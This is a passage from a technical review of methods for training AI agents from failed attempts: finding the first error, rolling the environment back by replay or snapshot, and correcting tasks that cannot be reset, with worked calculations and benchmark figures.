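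Agreement is much better on some tasks. In *CUADebug* (2026), annotators of computer-use attempts chose the same step 85.8% of the time before discussing their answers. For customer-service tasks, *TRAJDEBUG* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. On hard software bugs, at least two of *TRAJDEBUG*'s three annotators agreed in only 86 of 110 attempts, and the published benchmark leaves out the other 24. The benchmark's scores therefore describe the clearer failures, but a training method also has to handle the unclear ones.

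### What the teacher knows

Hindsight had mixed effects on GPT-4o's ability to find errors, even though a bad step should be easier to recognise once its consequences are visible. On the long Who&When records, Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that the model averaged 7.9% exact accuracy when it read one step at a time, without seeing later steps, and 4.4% when it read the whole record at once. When they accepted answers within five steps of the right one, reading the whole record did better, with 43.1% against 33.6%. Hindsight seems to have helped the model find the right area, while the long text made it harder to name the exact step. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of hindsight, because the one-step method stops at the first step it flags as an error, and decisive errors in this dataset tend to come early.

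A teacher that knows the outcome doesn't have to decide whether there is any error to find. Rahman and colleagues found that this decision is easier than locating the error. Models separated failed attempts from successful ones with an F1 score of about 88% on terminal tasks and about 70% on software tasks. (F1 combines the share of failures that were caught with the share of flagged attempts that had really failed.) A teacher that doesn't know the outcome, like the localiser in Tian and colleagues' MiRL, can also flag bad steps in attempts that go on to pass the tests.

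Giving a teacher a reference solution can raise or lower its accuracy at finding the first error. Putting the correct answer in GPT-4o's prompt raised the accuracy of its one-step method from 15.3% to 25.5% on the short Who&When records but lowered it from 8.8% to 7.0% on the long ones. On maths attempts, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a reference solution raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 26.6% to 35.8% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 46.0% to 38.1%.

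An experiment in *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason. A small model solved 71.7% of the problems in a maths competition without help and 99.2% with worked solutions in its prompt. In many of the new successes, the model took a conclusion from the solution without deriving it, and excluding these cases lowered the score to 75.8%. Likewise, a teacher with the solution may know that the student's answer is wrong without having followed the student's argument to the point where it fails.

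In almost every test, the first error is harder to find in longer attempts. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy on the first error was 11–22 points lower for the longest quarter of attempts, while accuracy in judging single steps fell by only 4–13 points. GPT-4o's accuracy on Who&When fell to nearly zero for records of 93 steps or more. These results are a good reason to use short branches like those in Speculative Rollback Correction. If a three-step branch contains an error, a random guess finds it a third of the time, about as often as strong models find it in a long record. However, the reviewer of a short branch has to judge it without seeing much of what happens later.

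Teachers find the first error most reliably when the task has formal rules. A simulator finds the first illegal move in a puzzle exactly, and the rule-guided teacher in CausalOPD found the first wrong step in 97–98% of faulty attempts.

### What PivotOPD's 77.8% measures

He and colleagues report a figure that looks far better than the others. In 77.8% of failed household attempts with a setback, at least one turn flagged by the teacher was within one turn of the first setback, as computed by the planning program. This is the average for two teachers:

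| Teacher | Success by this measure (%) | Same number of random turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 71.1 | 33.6 |
| 122 billion parameters | 84.4 | 28.1 |

The measure is lenient because the teacher can flag up to five turns, and a flag still counts as correct if it is off by one turn. In a 30-turn attempt, one random guess would be counted as correct about 10% of the time, and five random guesses about 43%. The random scores in the table correspond to three or four flagged turns per attempt.

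Both teachers are still far better than chance. But rollback requires choosing a single turn, and the figure doesn't show how often the teacher's earliest or most confident flag would have been right. Being one turn late also matters, since in the egg example it would leave the student holding the tomato. This imprecision matters less for PivotOPD because it never has to choose one point to return to. A false alarm only adds another hint, which He and colleagues argue does little harm.

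The test also leaves out failed attempts without a setback, which made up 41% of failures in the earlier analysis. The teacher also reads these attempts and may flag turns in them.

### Why guesses tend to come late

The step that looks worst is often a consequence of the first error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* calls this *downstream contamination*. In one Who&When record, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying to recover. A method that scores each step separately is likely to pick one of the failed recovery steps instead of step 12.

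SOAP, the method proposed there, passes suspicion backwards. It first gives each step a score $S_i$ according to how unusual the step looks inside a language model. It then measures how much attention the model pays to each earlier step when reading a later one, and uses this as a rough guide to which steps depend on which. The new score is

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma B_i,$$

where $B_i$ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly they depend on step $i$, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. In the egg example, suppose that taking the tomato scores 3 and the refused attempt to take the egg scores 4. The plain scores point to the refusal. With $\gamma = 0.5$, taking the tomato rises to $3 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5$, while the refusal stays at 4 because nothing follows it.

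With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of short Who&When records, compared with 17.5% when the same model read the whole record and named a step. SOAP doesn't need labelled steps to build its scores, but it uses some to choose settings such as $\gamma$. On one set of attempts from another benchmark, TraceElephant, it reached 23.2%, compared with 28.3% for a prompting method using GPT-4o.

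Models' internal activations may also contain more information about the error than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of small models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short records, compared with 14.3% for the model's answers under the best of three prompts. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the error and the parts that write the answer raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%.

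I would not attribute all of that gap to hidden knowledge. The classifier trained on labelled attempts from the same dataset, so it could learn, for example, that errors usually come early. The prompted model had no such examples. *ReCast* also found that raw activations only weakly separate root causes from other steps.

### Too late or too early

A rollback point can be too early or too late, and the two errors have different effects. If it is too late, the harmful step stays in the prefix, and the correction starts from an already damaged state. Whether the student also learns the harmful step depends on the loss. Speculative Rollback Correction trains on the student's accepted actions, so it would teach the mistake, whereas a method that masks the student's own turns would not.

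If the point comes too early, the program discards good work, and the teacher replaces an action that needed no correction. The student must then get past the real mistake by itself. In the household replays, a student that chose again at its first setback nearly always made the same choice, so an early correction may only postpone the failure. An early correction does less harm when the teacher keeps watching, because the teacher can correct the real mistake when it comes.

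A final verifier catches some of these misses. The replays allow a rough estimate of how many. A good action at the first setback led to success in 59% of cases, and one at a later turn in 17%. Suppose the teacher finds the right turn 30% of the time and otherwise picks a later one. Among the attempts that pass the verifier, the share corrected at the right turn is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.59}{0.3 \times 0.59 + 0.7 \times 0.17} \approx 0.60.$$

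The verifier doubles the share of well-placed corrections, but two in five of the attempts it accepts still have the correction in the wrong place. It also rejects 41% of the attempts with a well-placed correction, because the student fails later for some other reason. If the teacher finds the right turn half the time, the share of accepted attempts with a well-placed correction rises to about 78%.

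A verifier can't detect a bad step that the student later repaired or that happened to do no damage, such as an unchecked claim of success that turns out to be true.

### First errors in mathematics

Researchers studied this problem in written maths solutions before they turned to agents. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps. In each solution, the labels stop at the first wrong step. In the same year, Gladys Tyen and colleagues studied finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They found that language models were poor at finding mistakes in chains of reasoning but often reached the right answer once told where the mistake was. Zhang, Yin and colleagues describe a later benchmark, ProcessBench, in which a model must name the earliest wrong step in a maths solution or confirm that there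 is none.

Errors are easier to locate in maths than in most agent tasks. AgenTracer found the exact step containing the error in 57.6% of maths attempts, compared with 18.9% for code and about 36% for general agent tasks. All three figures come from its own dataset, so the labels follow the same rules.

Shen and colleagues use the first error to train students on maths problems. Their method, root-cause-guided distillation, works as follows:

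1. The student writes its solution in numbered stages.
2. If the answer is wrong, a larger model compares the attempt with a reference solution. It names the earliest stage with a substantive error and rewrites that stage, keeping to the student's own approach.
3. The student continues from the repaired stage without seeing the reference solution. If it fails again, the larger model looks for an error in the new text only.
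4. If the student succeeds within the allowed number of repairs, a frozen copy of the original student acts as teacher. At the wrong stage, the teacher sees an explanation of the error. At the stages before it, the teacher sees a short derivation of the repaired result. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities on the text it wrote before the repair, with a much lower weight on the sound stages.
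5. If the repairs run out, the teacher sees the reference solution and supervises the whole original attempt.

The table gives average accuracy on three maths competitions.

| Training | 1.7B student (%) | 4B student (%) | 8B student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
| Reference solution at every step | 40.3 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| Best other distillation method | 42.2 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
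| Root-cause-guided distillation | 44.2 | 66.1 | 66.9 |

The leads over the best other method are only 1.4–2.0 points, and the competitions have 90 problems in total. It is more telling that the smallest student scored 40.6%, about the same as with the reference solution alone, when Shen and colleagues trusted the diagnosis without checking whether the student could continue from the repair. Locating the error seems to have helped little unless a successful continuation confirmed the repair.

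In a separate test on 100 wrong answers, 51% became correct after one repair, 85% after two and 95% after three. Some of this rise probably comes from the extra tries, since the student writes a new ending each time. Allowing more repairs did not always improve training. The smallest student scored 41.9% with one allowed repair, 44.2% with two and 42.8% with three.

Shen and colleagues also examined 88 failed solutions to see how training had changed the student around the error. They excluded 30, for reasons that included an unreliable diagnosis and text that didn't divide properly into stages, which left 58. At the stage containing the error, their student was only 4% closer to the corrective teacher than a student trained with the reference solution throughout. In the sound reasoning before the error, it had drifted 45% less from the original model than the other student had. Much of the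 benefit of locating the error may therefore come from leaving the good prefix alone, but this result covers only failures that were clear enough to diagnose.

### Searching by rerunning the attempt

A program can rerun the attempt from different steps instead of relying on a teacher's judgement, but testing every step this way takes a lot of compute. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) therefore uses binary search to find the first step after which the student can no longer succeed. The program starts in the middle of the failed attempt. If any continuation from there succeeds, it searches the later half, and if none does, it searches the earlier half. A 30-step attempt needs about five tests instead of 30. With eight continuations per test, that is about 40 continuations instead of 240.

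The search can go wrong when success from a sound state is possible but unlikely. If the student succeeds 30% of the time from such a state, all eight continuations will fail with probability $0.7^8$, or about 6%. At a success rate of 10%, the probability is 43%. When all eight fail, the search places the error earlier and never checks the later half again.

The search can also overshoot a recoverable mistake. In the household replays, the student still succeeded 8% of the time after the first setback. At that rate, eight continuations would include at least one success about half the time, and the search would then move past the mistake. This happens because the search looks for the point after which the student can no longer recover, which can be much later than the first harmful step.

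*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples one step from the same agent and measures how the outcomes change. The method needs no teacher to supply a correction, but it has trouble with a mistake that the agent makes almost every time. In the household replays, resampling would make the first setback look unimportant, although a better action at that step rescued most attempts.

A model can also run a binary search by reading alone, repeatedly choosing the half of the record that seems to contain the error. On long Who&When records, GPT-4o used about 35,000 tokens per attempt this way and found the exact step 6.9% of the time. Reading one step at a time used 88,000 tokens and found it 7.9% of the time. The best result, 12.3%, came from first identifying the responsible agent and then checking only that agent's steps, which used 149,000 tokens.

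### Rolling back far enough

If it is unclear which step contains the first error, the program can return to a point that is probably early enough. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) uses *conformal prediction* to choose this point. This statistical method turns uncertain scores into a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Here each set is an unbroken run of steps, and the program rolls back to the first step in it.

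The version they use for rollback needs a collection of failed attempts with known decisive errors. Suppose there are nine, and the target is 80%. A model gives every step a suspicion score. For each labelled attempt, the program adds the scores from the decisive error to the end and divides by the total number of steps. Say the nine results, in order, are

$$0.10,\ 0.15,\ 0.18,\ 0.22,\ 0.25,\ 0.30,\ 0.33,\ 0.40,\ 0.55.$$

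The threshold is the result at position $(9+1) \times 0.8 = 8$, which is 0.40.

Now a new attempt fails after six steps, with suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The program works backwards from the end:

| Steps in the set | Sum of scores | Sum divided by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 5–6 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 4–6 | 1.7 | 0.28 |
| 3–6 | 2.3 | 0.38 |
| 2–6 | 2.5 | 0.42 |

Adding step 2 would exceed the threshold, so the set is steps 3 to 6 and the program returns to just before step 3. Step 4 is the most suspicious step, but returning to just before it would be too late if the real error was at step 3.

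If the new attempt comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the combined order. It therefore has an 80% chance of falling within the first eight, and when it does, the set includes the error. This guarantee holds however poor the suspicion scores are, but poor scores can make the set very long. The 80% is also an average over attempts, so the rate for a particular kind of failure can be lower.

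Feng and colleagues tested rollback on school-level maths problems, deliberately causing an error at a known step. Their scorer, a small model trained on similar data, found the exact step 73.1% of the time. GPT-4o mini, used as a scorer without this training, found it 11.0% of the time, slightly below chance. After each rollback, the system received a record of its failed attempt and planned again.

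| Where most errors were | Share of steps in the set (%) | Success after conformal rollback (%) | Success from the most suspicious step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 77 | 76 |
| Middle | 65 | 68 | 67 |
| Late | 40 | 75 | 71 |

The differences in success are within one standard deviation. The conformal sets reached back far enough in 81–82% of attempts with middle or late errors, close to the 80% target. Returning to the most suspicious step went back far enough in 86% of attempts in both groups, but it comes with no guarantee. With such an accurate scorer, the conformal method helps control the risk but does not clearly improve recovery.

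The first error is harder to find in real agent records. On Who&When, with GPT-4o mini as the scorer and the same 80% target, the version used for rollback kept 88% of the steps in its set. Another version kept 69%, but its sets always begin at the first step, so rolling back to the start of the set would mean restarting the task.

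## Restoring an earlier state by replay or snapshot

Once a program has chosen the step to return to, it has to put the environment back into the state before that step. If the student only writes text, deleting the end of the text is enough. An agent that runs commands or clicks through a website also changes things outside its own history. A rollback that misses one of them can leave the student in a state that no real attempt would produce:

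| Part of the state | What can go wrong if the rollback misses it |
|---|---|
| Files | A package from a later step is still there |
| Running programs | A server still holds later settings in memory |
| Data on a website's server | A mistaken order is still in the account |
| The open page | A half-completed form is empty, or a menu has closed |
| Clock | A login has expired |
| Random numbers | A game responds differently to the same move |
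| The agent's context | The student reads about a mistake that the environment no longer contains |

The contents of a snapshot depend on the environment. For Atari games, *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) saves the emulator's state along with its random-number generator, step counters and most recent frames. For an agent that talks to a simulated user, *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the dialogue, the tools' database and the user's internal state. *Belayer* (2026) restores only files and running programs, because its sandbox stops the agent from changing anything outside it.

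The files and the running program's state must be restored from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring only the files leaves the program with file contents in memory that no longer exist, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since its state was saved.

Systems differ most in how they treat the agent's context. *Planarian* (2026) leaves it unchanged, so it still includes what the agent tried. *Returning to Development States* (2026) restores the machine but starts the agent with a fresh context. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the matching context after every turn and restores it together with the machine. Training on a good prefix requires this matching context, because the prefix is the student's input when it learns the correction.

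### The cost of replay

With replay, the program resets the environment and executes the recorded actions before the chosen step. It needs no model and stores only the list of actions. But every rollback starts again from the beginning. If a 30-step attempt has rollbacks at steps 5, 14 and 22, the program repeats $4 + 13 + 21 = 38$ actions, more than the 30 in the original attempt.

This cost grows with the square of the attempt's length. If each of $H$ steps leads to a rollback with probability $q$, the expected number of repeated actions is

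$$q\,[0 + 1 + \dots + (H-1)] = \frac{q\,H(H-1)}{2}.$$

With $q = 0.1$, replay takes about 44 actions for a 30-step attempt and 177 for a 60-step one. Replay takes more actions than the attempt itself once the attempt's length $H$ exceeds $1 + 2/q$, which is 21 steps for this $q$.

Chai and colleagues timed both methods for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Replaying ten steps took 15.7 seconds in a phone environment and 11.3 seconds in a computer-use environment, while restoring a saved state took about 3 seconds in both. If replay time is proportional to the number of actions, replaying the 38 actions above would take about a minute in the phone environment, and three restorations would take about 9 seconds. These figures exclude the time needed to save the states.

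Replay can be slow in text environments too. PivotOPD's first recovery turn needs no replay, and on household tasks it added 28.5 seconds to each training step. Training two recovery turns requires replay, and He and colleagues found that this raised the added time to 328.7 seconds. A third turn added another 66 seconds. It continues in the environment that the program has already rebuilt, so most of the increase at the second turn probably comes from replay.

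### The cost of snapshots

Unlike replay, snapshots take time at every step where the program saves one, even if no rollback follows. Dong and colleagues timed several systems on recorded searches for software fixes, in which an agent often returns to an earlier state and tries something else. The last column of the table applies their average times to a 30-step attempt with a snapshot at every step and three rollbacks.

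| Method | Save (s) | Restore (s) | 30 steps, 3 rollbacks (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and replay the actions | 0.31, once | 14.2 | 43 |
| E2B, virtual machine | 1.07 | 0.42 | 33 |
| CubeSandbox, virtual machine | 0.84 | 0.64 | 27 |
| Firecracker, virtual machine, changes only | 0.65 | 2.57 | 27 |
| CRIU (saves running programs) and a file copy | 0.57 | 0.61 | 19 |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.3 |

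Apart from DeltaBox, the snapshot systems save less time than one would expect from their restore times. E2B restores a state 33 times as fast as replay but saves only about a fifth of the time over the whole attempt. Replay also looks unusually slow here, because 45% of its 14.2 seconds went to restarting the agent and reloading its indexes inside the sandbox. If the agent runs elsewhere, three replays would take about 24 seconds, less than E2B needs.

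Two things favour snapshots over replay in practice. First, a program can save a state while the model is still writing its next action. With CRIU, this reduced the average wait per snapshot from over half a second to 0.09 seconds. Second, training methods often return to the same state repeatedly. MiRL, for example, makes 16 attempts from each prefix, so one snapshot could replace 16 replays.

Dong and colleagues made DeltaBox fast by saving only what has changed. In their searches, an average step changed 12.2% of the agent program's memory and about 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts a new writable layer on top, so it can restore earlier files by switching layers. For running programs, it keeps a frozen copy in memory and restores the program by starting a new copy from it. Saving and restoring took 1–2% of total search time, compared with 42% for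 E2B and 46% for CubeSandbox.

Snapshots also take up storage. For a machine with 8 GB of memory, full memory snapshots of every step in a single 30-step attempt would need up to 240 GB. Tian and colleagues give storage as their reason for not saving the container at every step in MiRL. Some methods need fewer snapshots. The teacher in Speculative Rollback Correction can return only to a step in the current branch, so with three-step branches the main attempt would need at most three snapshots at a time. In MiRL, the localiser flags a command before it runs, so the program could save the state then. It would have saved 12,746 snapshots, one per recorded error, and would not have needed replay.

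### How often replay works

To start training from a prefix, Tian and colleagues rerun its commands in a fresh container and compare the outputs with the recorded ones. They keep the prefix only if every output matches exactly, which left them with 219 of their 640 prefixes (34%). They explain that many containers don't reliably reproduce the same outputs, because a command's output can depend on the time, random numbers or the network.

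In the household tasks, by contrast, He and colleagues' replays reproduced the outcome of all 420 attempts, so the true failure rate is probably below about 0.7%. This test was easier because it compared only final outcomes, not every line of output, but the environment is also much simpler. During training, He and colleagues apply a stricter check and abandon the recovery if the observation at the end of the replayed prefix differs at all from the recorded one.

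A low success rate doesn't require very unreliable commands, because a prefix passes only if all of them reproduce. If each command does so with probability $r$, independently of the others, a prefix of $n$ commands passes with probability $r^n$. With $r = 0.947$:

| Commands in the prefix | Chance that all outputs match |
|---|---|
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 20 | 34% |
| 40 | 11% |

If prefixes have 20 commands and failures are independent, a 5.3% failure rate per command is enough to produce MiRL's 34%. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, though, because a task that downloads live data may fail every time, while one that only sorts local files may never fail.

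### The bias in what remains

Discarding the failures changes what the student practises on. Suppose half the prefixes come from environments where every command reproduces, and half from environments where each command reproduces 90% of the time. In both, half the prefixes have 5 commands and half have 20. Of 100 prefixes in each group, the number that pass is:

| Environment | 5 commands | 20 commands |
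|---|---|---|
| Fully reproducible | 100 | 100 |
| 90% per command | 59 | 12 |

Reproducible environments now supply 74% of the prefixes, up from 50%, and the share of long prefixes has fallen from 50% to 41%. Long prefixes from unreliable environments have almost disappeared. A student trained on the remaining prefixes gets little practice with errors late in a task, or with slow networks and changing data. It may also learn not to repeat a failed command unchanged, since doing so is usually pointless in a reproducible container, even though it can be sensible when the network has briefly failed.

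Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the check may bias their training data. It also left only four of the eight recurring errors with enough prefixes for a before-and-after test, so the measured reductions apply to errors in reproducible environments. The benchmark tasks on which MiRL improved did not have to pass the check.

### Matching outputs and matching states

Comparing outputs is an imperfect test of whether replay has reached the right state. A command that saves a random password to a file may print nothing, so its output matches on every run even though the file differs. The output can also match when a program starts in the background and fails silently.

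Outputs can also differ when the states are identical. A test may report 0.41 seconds on the first run and 0.43 on the second, although no file that matters has changed. MiRL's check would discard that prefix. But ignoring all such differences would be unsafe. If the student reads a program's process number and then uses it to stop the program, the same command will fail on replay because the number has changed.

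Liu and colleagues compared ways of recognising that a new attempt at a software task has reached a state already in storage. Of 248 attempts, 2 (0.8%) had a match when commands and outputs had to be identical, and 91 (36.7%) had one when the contents of the files were compared instead. Different histories therefore often lead to the same files. These results can't be used to estimate how many of MiRL's 421 discarded prefixes were usable, because Liu and colleagues compared separate attempts, whose commands could differ as well as their outputs.

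Reading all the files took 79 milliseconds per comparison, which adds up when hundreds of machines run at once, so Liu and colleagues also tried a partial match, which compares short summaries of the changes to the files and ignores superficial differences. It took 0.2 milliseconds and found 35 matches (14.1%), none of them false. A rerun check for training could make a similar compromise, such as ignoring timestamps in the output and comparing the files that the task's tests examine.

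### Replaying a web session

*Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* rolls back by replay. The program resets the website, reopens the application and repeats the earlier actions, including the teacher's corrections. It skips any declaration that the task is finished, since that would end the attempt. It keeps hover actions and mouse movements, even though they seem to change nothing, because some buttons appear only when the pointer is over them.

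Replaying the same clicks may not restore the same page. Chai and colleagues warn that replay drifts when pages load at different speeds or contain animations. For example, a click that arrives before a menu has opened may hit whatever is underneath. In Speculative Rollback Correction, the teacher writes its correction from a new screenshot of the restored page, so the correction should fit that page even if replay has drifted. But the student's history would then no longer explain how it reached that page. The designers list faithful replay as an assumption and name hidden changes in a website's state as a case where the method can fail.

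The log of one large collection run lists 1,488 completed tasks, 693 timeouts (about 30%), 8 stuck tasks and 124 missing ones. Replay may have caused some of the timeouts, since in a 30-step attempt with a correction at every fifth step, the program would execute 99 old actions again. But a slow teacher or a student going in circles could also use up the time limit, and the log doesn't show which of these caused the timeouts.

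### Replaying less and saving less

Web agents can shorten the replay by using page addresses. *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) loads the nearest earlier address it has stored and repeats only the actions after it. Loading the target page's address directly would often restore the wrong state, because an address doesn't record a half-completed form or which tabs were open. *WebOperator* (2025) first tries the replay in a second browser tab, so a failed replay doesn't disturb the page the agent is on. Neither technique by itself reverses a change to the server's data, such as an order the agent has placed.

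Saving the state every few steps combines replay with snapshots. If the program does this after every fifth step in the attempt with rollbacks at steps 5, 14 and 22, it replays 4 actions from the start, 3 from the snapshot after step 10 and 1 from the snapshot after step 20. The total is 8 repeated actions instead of 38. Short replays are also more likely to succeed. With a 94.7% success rate per command, returning to step 22 succeeds 95% of the time from the nearest snapshot and 32% of the time from the beginning.

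Snapshots don't have to be evenly spaced. *Returning to Development States* saves the machine's state when the agent has made useful progress, for instance after it edits files or runs tests. Subgoals like these are natural places to return to, but if an edit was the first harmful step, the program has to go back to a snapshot taken before it and replay from there.

A third option is to restore only what the task depends on. Liu and colleagues' system, SPROUT, doesn't let the agent leave programs running in the background, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on the disk and the system never has to save the machine's memory. After each turn it stores the parts of the disk that have changed, and to go back it starts a fresh machine from the saved disk. The drawback is that the student can't practise tasks in which a server has to keep running between turns.

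SPROUT uses these snapshots for reinforcement learning. When attempts fail, the model reviews them with the test results, chooses earlier turns to resume from and writes the first new action. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this reduced the time per training step from 3.77 to 2.28 hours. The trained model also solved more tasks on three benchmarks:

| Tasks solved (%) | Untrained | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
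| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | 62.7 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | 37.2 | 33.6 | 40.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 49.4 | 39.3 | 64.0 |

GRPO did worse than no training on two of the three, so the lead over it partly reflects a weak baseline. The gains also can't come from snapshots alone, because SPROUT adds guidance about what to do after returning to a saved state. In a separate test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of the DeepSWE tasks in single attempts and 85.8% with SPROUT. When it returned to saved states without the new first action, it solved 49.6%, so returning alone helped little, as in the household replays.

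## Correcting errors in tasks that cannot be reset

Replay and snapshots need an environment that a program can return to an earlier state. Robots, live websites and real email accounts seldom allow this, for different reasons:

| Situation | Example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A reset is slow or needs a person | A robot drops the shirt it was putting on a hanger | Someone must pick the shirt up, and it never lies exactly as it did before |
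| Further actions can reverse the mistake | An agent picks the wrong colour in an online shop | The agent must know which action reverses it |
| The effect is permanent | An agent emails the wrong person, or a robot breaks a cup | No later action removes the effect |

One task can contain more than one of these situations. In WebShop, the simulated shop from the PivotOPD experiments, the agent can correct a wrong colour or size with one click before it buys the item. Clicking "buy now" ends the attempt, so if the colour is still wrong at that point, the whole attempt is lost.

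### When correction comes too late

How hard a task is to reset is separate from its recoverability factor $u$, the largest extra cost that one wrong action leaves for a teacher who takes over for the rest of the task. A teacher can easily pick up a dropped shirt, so $u$ may be small even though nobody can recreate the same drop. In a simulated mail program, the training program can restore the mailbox in seconds after a message is sent, but $u$ may be large because the deployed agent can't unsend the message.

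A simple model shows how $u$ affects the value of teaching recovery. Suppose the student makes a serious mistake with probability $p$. If it doesn't recover, it loses $D$ turns. If it recovers as well as the teacher would, it loses $d$ turns, where $d$ is at most $u$. With a recovery rate of $\rho$, the expected loss is

$$p\,[\rho\, d + (1-\rho)\, D].$$

Raising the recovery rate by one point saves an amount proportional to $D - d$, which shrinks to zero as $d$ approaches $D$. The table uses $p = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $D = 20$.

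| Turns lost despite recovery ($d$) | Expected loss | Saved by raising $\rho$ to 0.8 | Saved by halving $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.30 | 1.62 | 1.65 |
| 15 | 5.25 | 0.45 | 2.63 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

When recovery is cheap, teaching it is worth about as much as preventing half the mistakes. When the damage is permanent, only prevention helps.

### Correcting the record

Finding the first error is useful even when the task cannot be reset to that point. Suppose an email agent replies to everyone on a thread instead of only to the sender. The training program still has the text that the agent read before choosing this action. A teacher can read the same text and write the correct action, and the agent can train on the text and the correction without access to the mail server.

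PivotOPD uses recorded contexts in this way for prevention and for its first recovery turn. Only later recovery turns need a live environment.

One recovery turn may be enough for many tasks. A single turn worked best on WebShop and on the search questions. However, He and colleagues had to cut the weight of the recovery loss to a quarter to keep training stable with two turns on WebShop, so the second turn may have failed to help because it was hard to train on rather than because the student had nothing more to learn.

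A single recovery turn also seems to affect later turns. In a household run with one such turn, He and colleagues measured how far the student's responses were from those of a copy given the teacher's hint. At every turn they plotted after the mistake, a student trained only on prevention was at least twice as far from its own hinted copy.

The weakness of this approach is that it never tests whether the proposed action would have helped. A program can check only whether the student could have taken it. On household and shopping tasks, the recorded observation lists the permitted actions, so the program can discard any suggestion that is not listed. For a search query, it can check only the format.

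Cui and colleagues found that unchecked corrections can do harm in tool use, and Shen and colleagues found the same in maths. Maths text is easy to continue from any point, so a correction there is easy to test, but an email agent can't test a better reply on a thread that has already received the wrong one.

Labelling a record is also harder for a person who controls a machine than for a model that writes text. Ordinary DAgger records the human's actions as labels while the student may be in control, so a vehicle may not respond to the human's steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) warn in *HG-DAgger* that this can reduce safety and will likely worsen the labels, because the controls seem to lag. People who teach robots therefore usually take over the controls.

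### Moving the robot back by hand

An operator who has taken over can perform a physical version of rollback. In Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, the student controls two robot arms and has already trained on complete human demonstrations. Further training works as follows:

1. The operator watches the robot and takes over with a virtual-reality controller when failure seems imminent.
2. The operator moves the robot back to a familiar position. A heat map on the camera image shows where the grippers often were in the original demonstrations.
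3. From there, the operator demonstrates the current part of the task.
4. The episode ends, even if later parts of the task remain.
5. The student trains on both human segments and on any attempts it completed without help. The data leaves out the robot's own steps from interrupted attempts.

In software, the training program discards the steps after the error, so the student isn't trained on the return. RaC instead includes the return movement in the training data, so the robot learns to back up and try again when no operator is present. Nobody has to find the first error, because the operator only has to notice that failure is near and choose a position from which the robot usually succeeds.

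Hu and colleagues end the episode after the correction because the later parts would otherwise start from situations the human had helped create. In their simulated assembly task, ending early gave better results than letting the robot continue, for the same amount of data.

On hanging a shirt, RaC matched systems that had used far more data:

| System | Training data (hours) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
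| RaC | 5 | 78.3 |
| ALOHA Unleashed | About 89 | 75.0 |
| GR-3 | 116, plus image and text data | About 63.6 |

RaC succeeded in 47 of 60 trials, with a standard error of about 5 points, so its lead over ALOHA Unleashed could be due to chance. The large saving in data is more convincing, but the systems used different robots and models. On a single robot, Hu and colleagues found that RaC needed at most half as much data for shirt hanging as training on complete demonstrations. RaC also beat their version of HG-DAgger, in which operators correct the robot from wherever it is, on all three real tasks (hanging a shirt, sealing a container and packing a takeaway box).

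Operators seldom move backwards unless told to. On the simulated task, ordinary interventions contained 3 to 10 frames of forward correction for each frame of recovery, compared with 1 to 2 under RaC's rule.

Hu and colleagues argue that retries make the chance of never succeeding fall exponentially. This requires every return to work and every new try to be independent of the last. Suppose a try succeeds with probability $s$, and after a failure the robot gets back to a familiar state with probability $r$. With unlimited retries, the chance of success is

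$$\frac{s}{1 - r(1-s)}.$$

If $s = 0.6$ and $r = 0.9$, retries can raise success from 60% to at most 94%. With $r = 0.5$, the limit is 75%. Retries add almost nothing if the robot makes the same mistake every time, as the student in the household replays nearly always did. Successful policies in RaC's later rounds made more recovery movements, but they had also trained on more data, so we can't tell how much the retries contributed.

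### Going back or correcting on the spot

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare returning to an earlier state with correcting the current one. Its benchmark starts a robot in the middle of a simulated task that has already gone wrong. The student, $\pi_{0.5}$, is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one condition, the student starts 30 steps before the trouble. In another, it starts in the bad state, and a second model, trained on successful recoveries by other robot models, takes over for 30 steps.

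| Condition | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| The student continues alone from the bad state | 64.4 |
| The student starts 30 steps earlier | 74.0 |
| The second model corrects for 30 steps | 71.2 |
| A monitor decides when to go back 30 steps | 77.0 |
| A monitor decides when the second model corrects | 75.5 |

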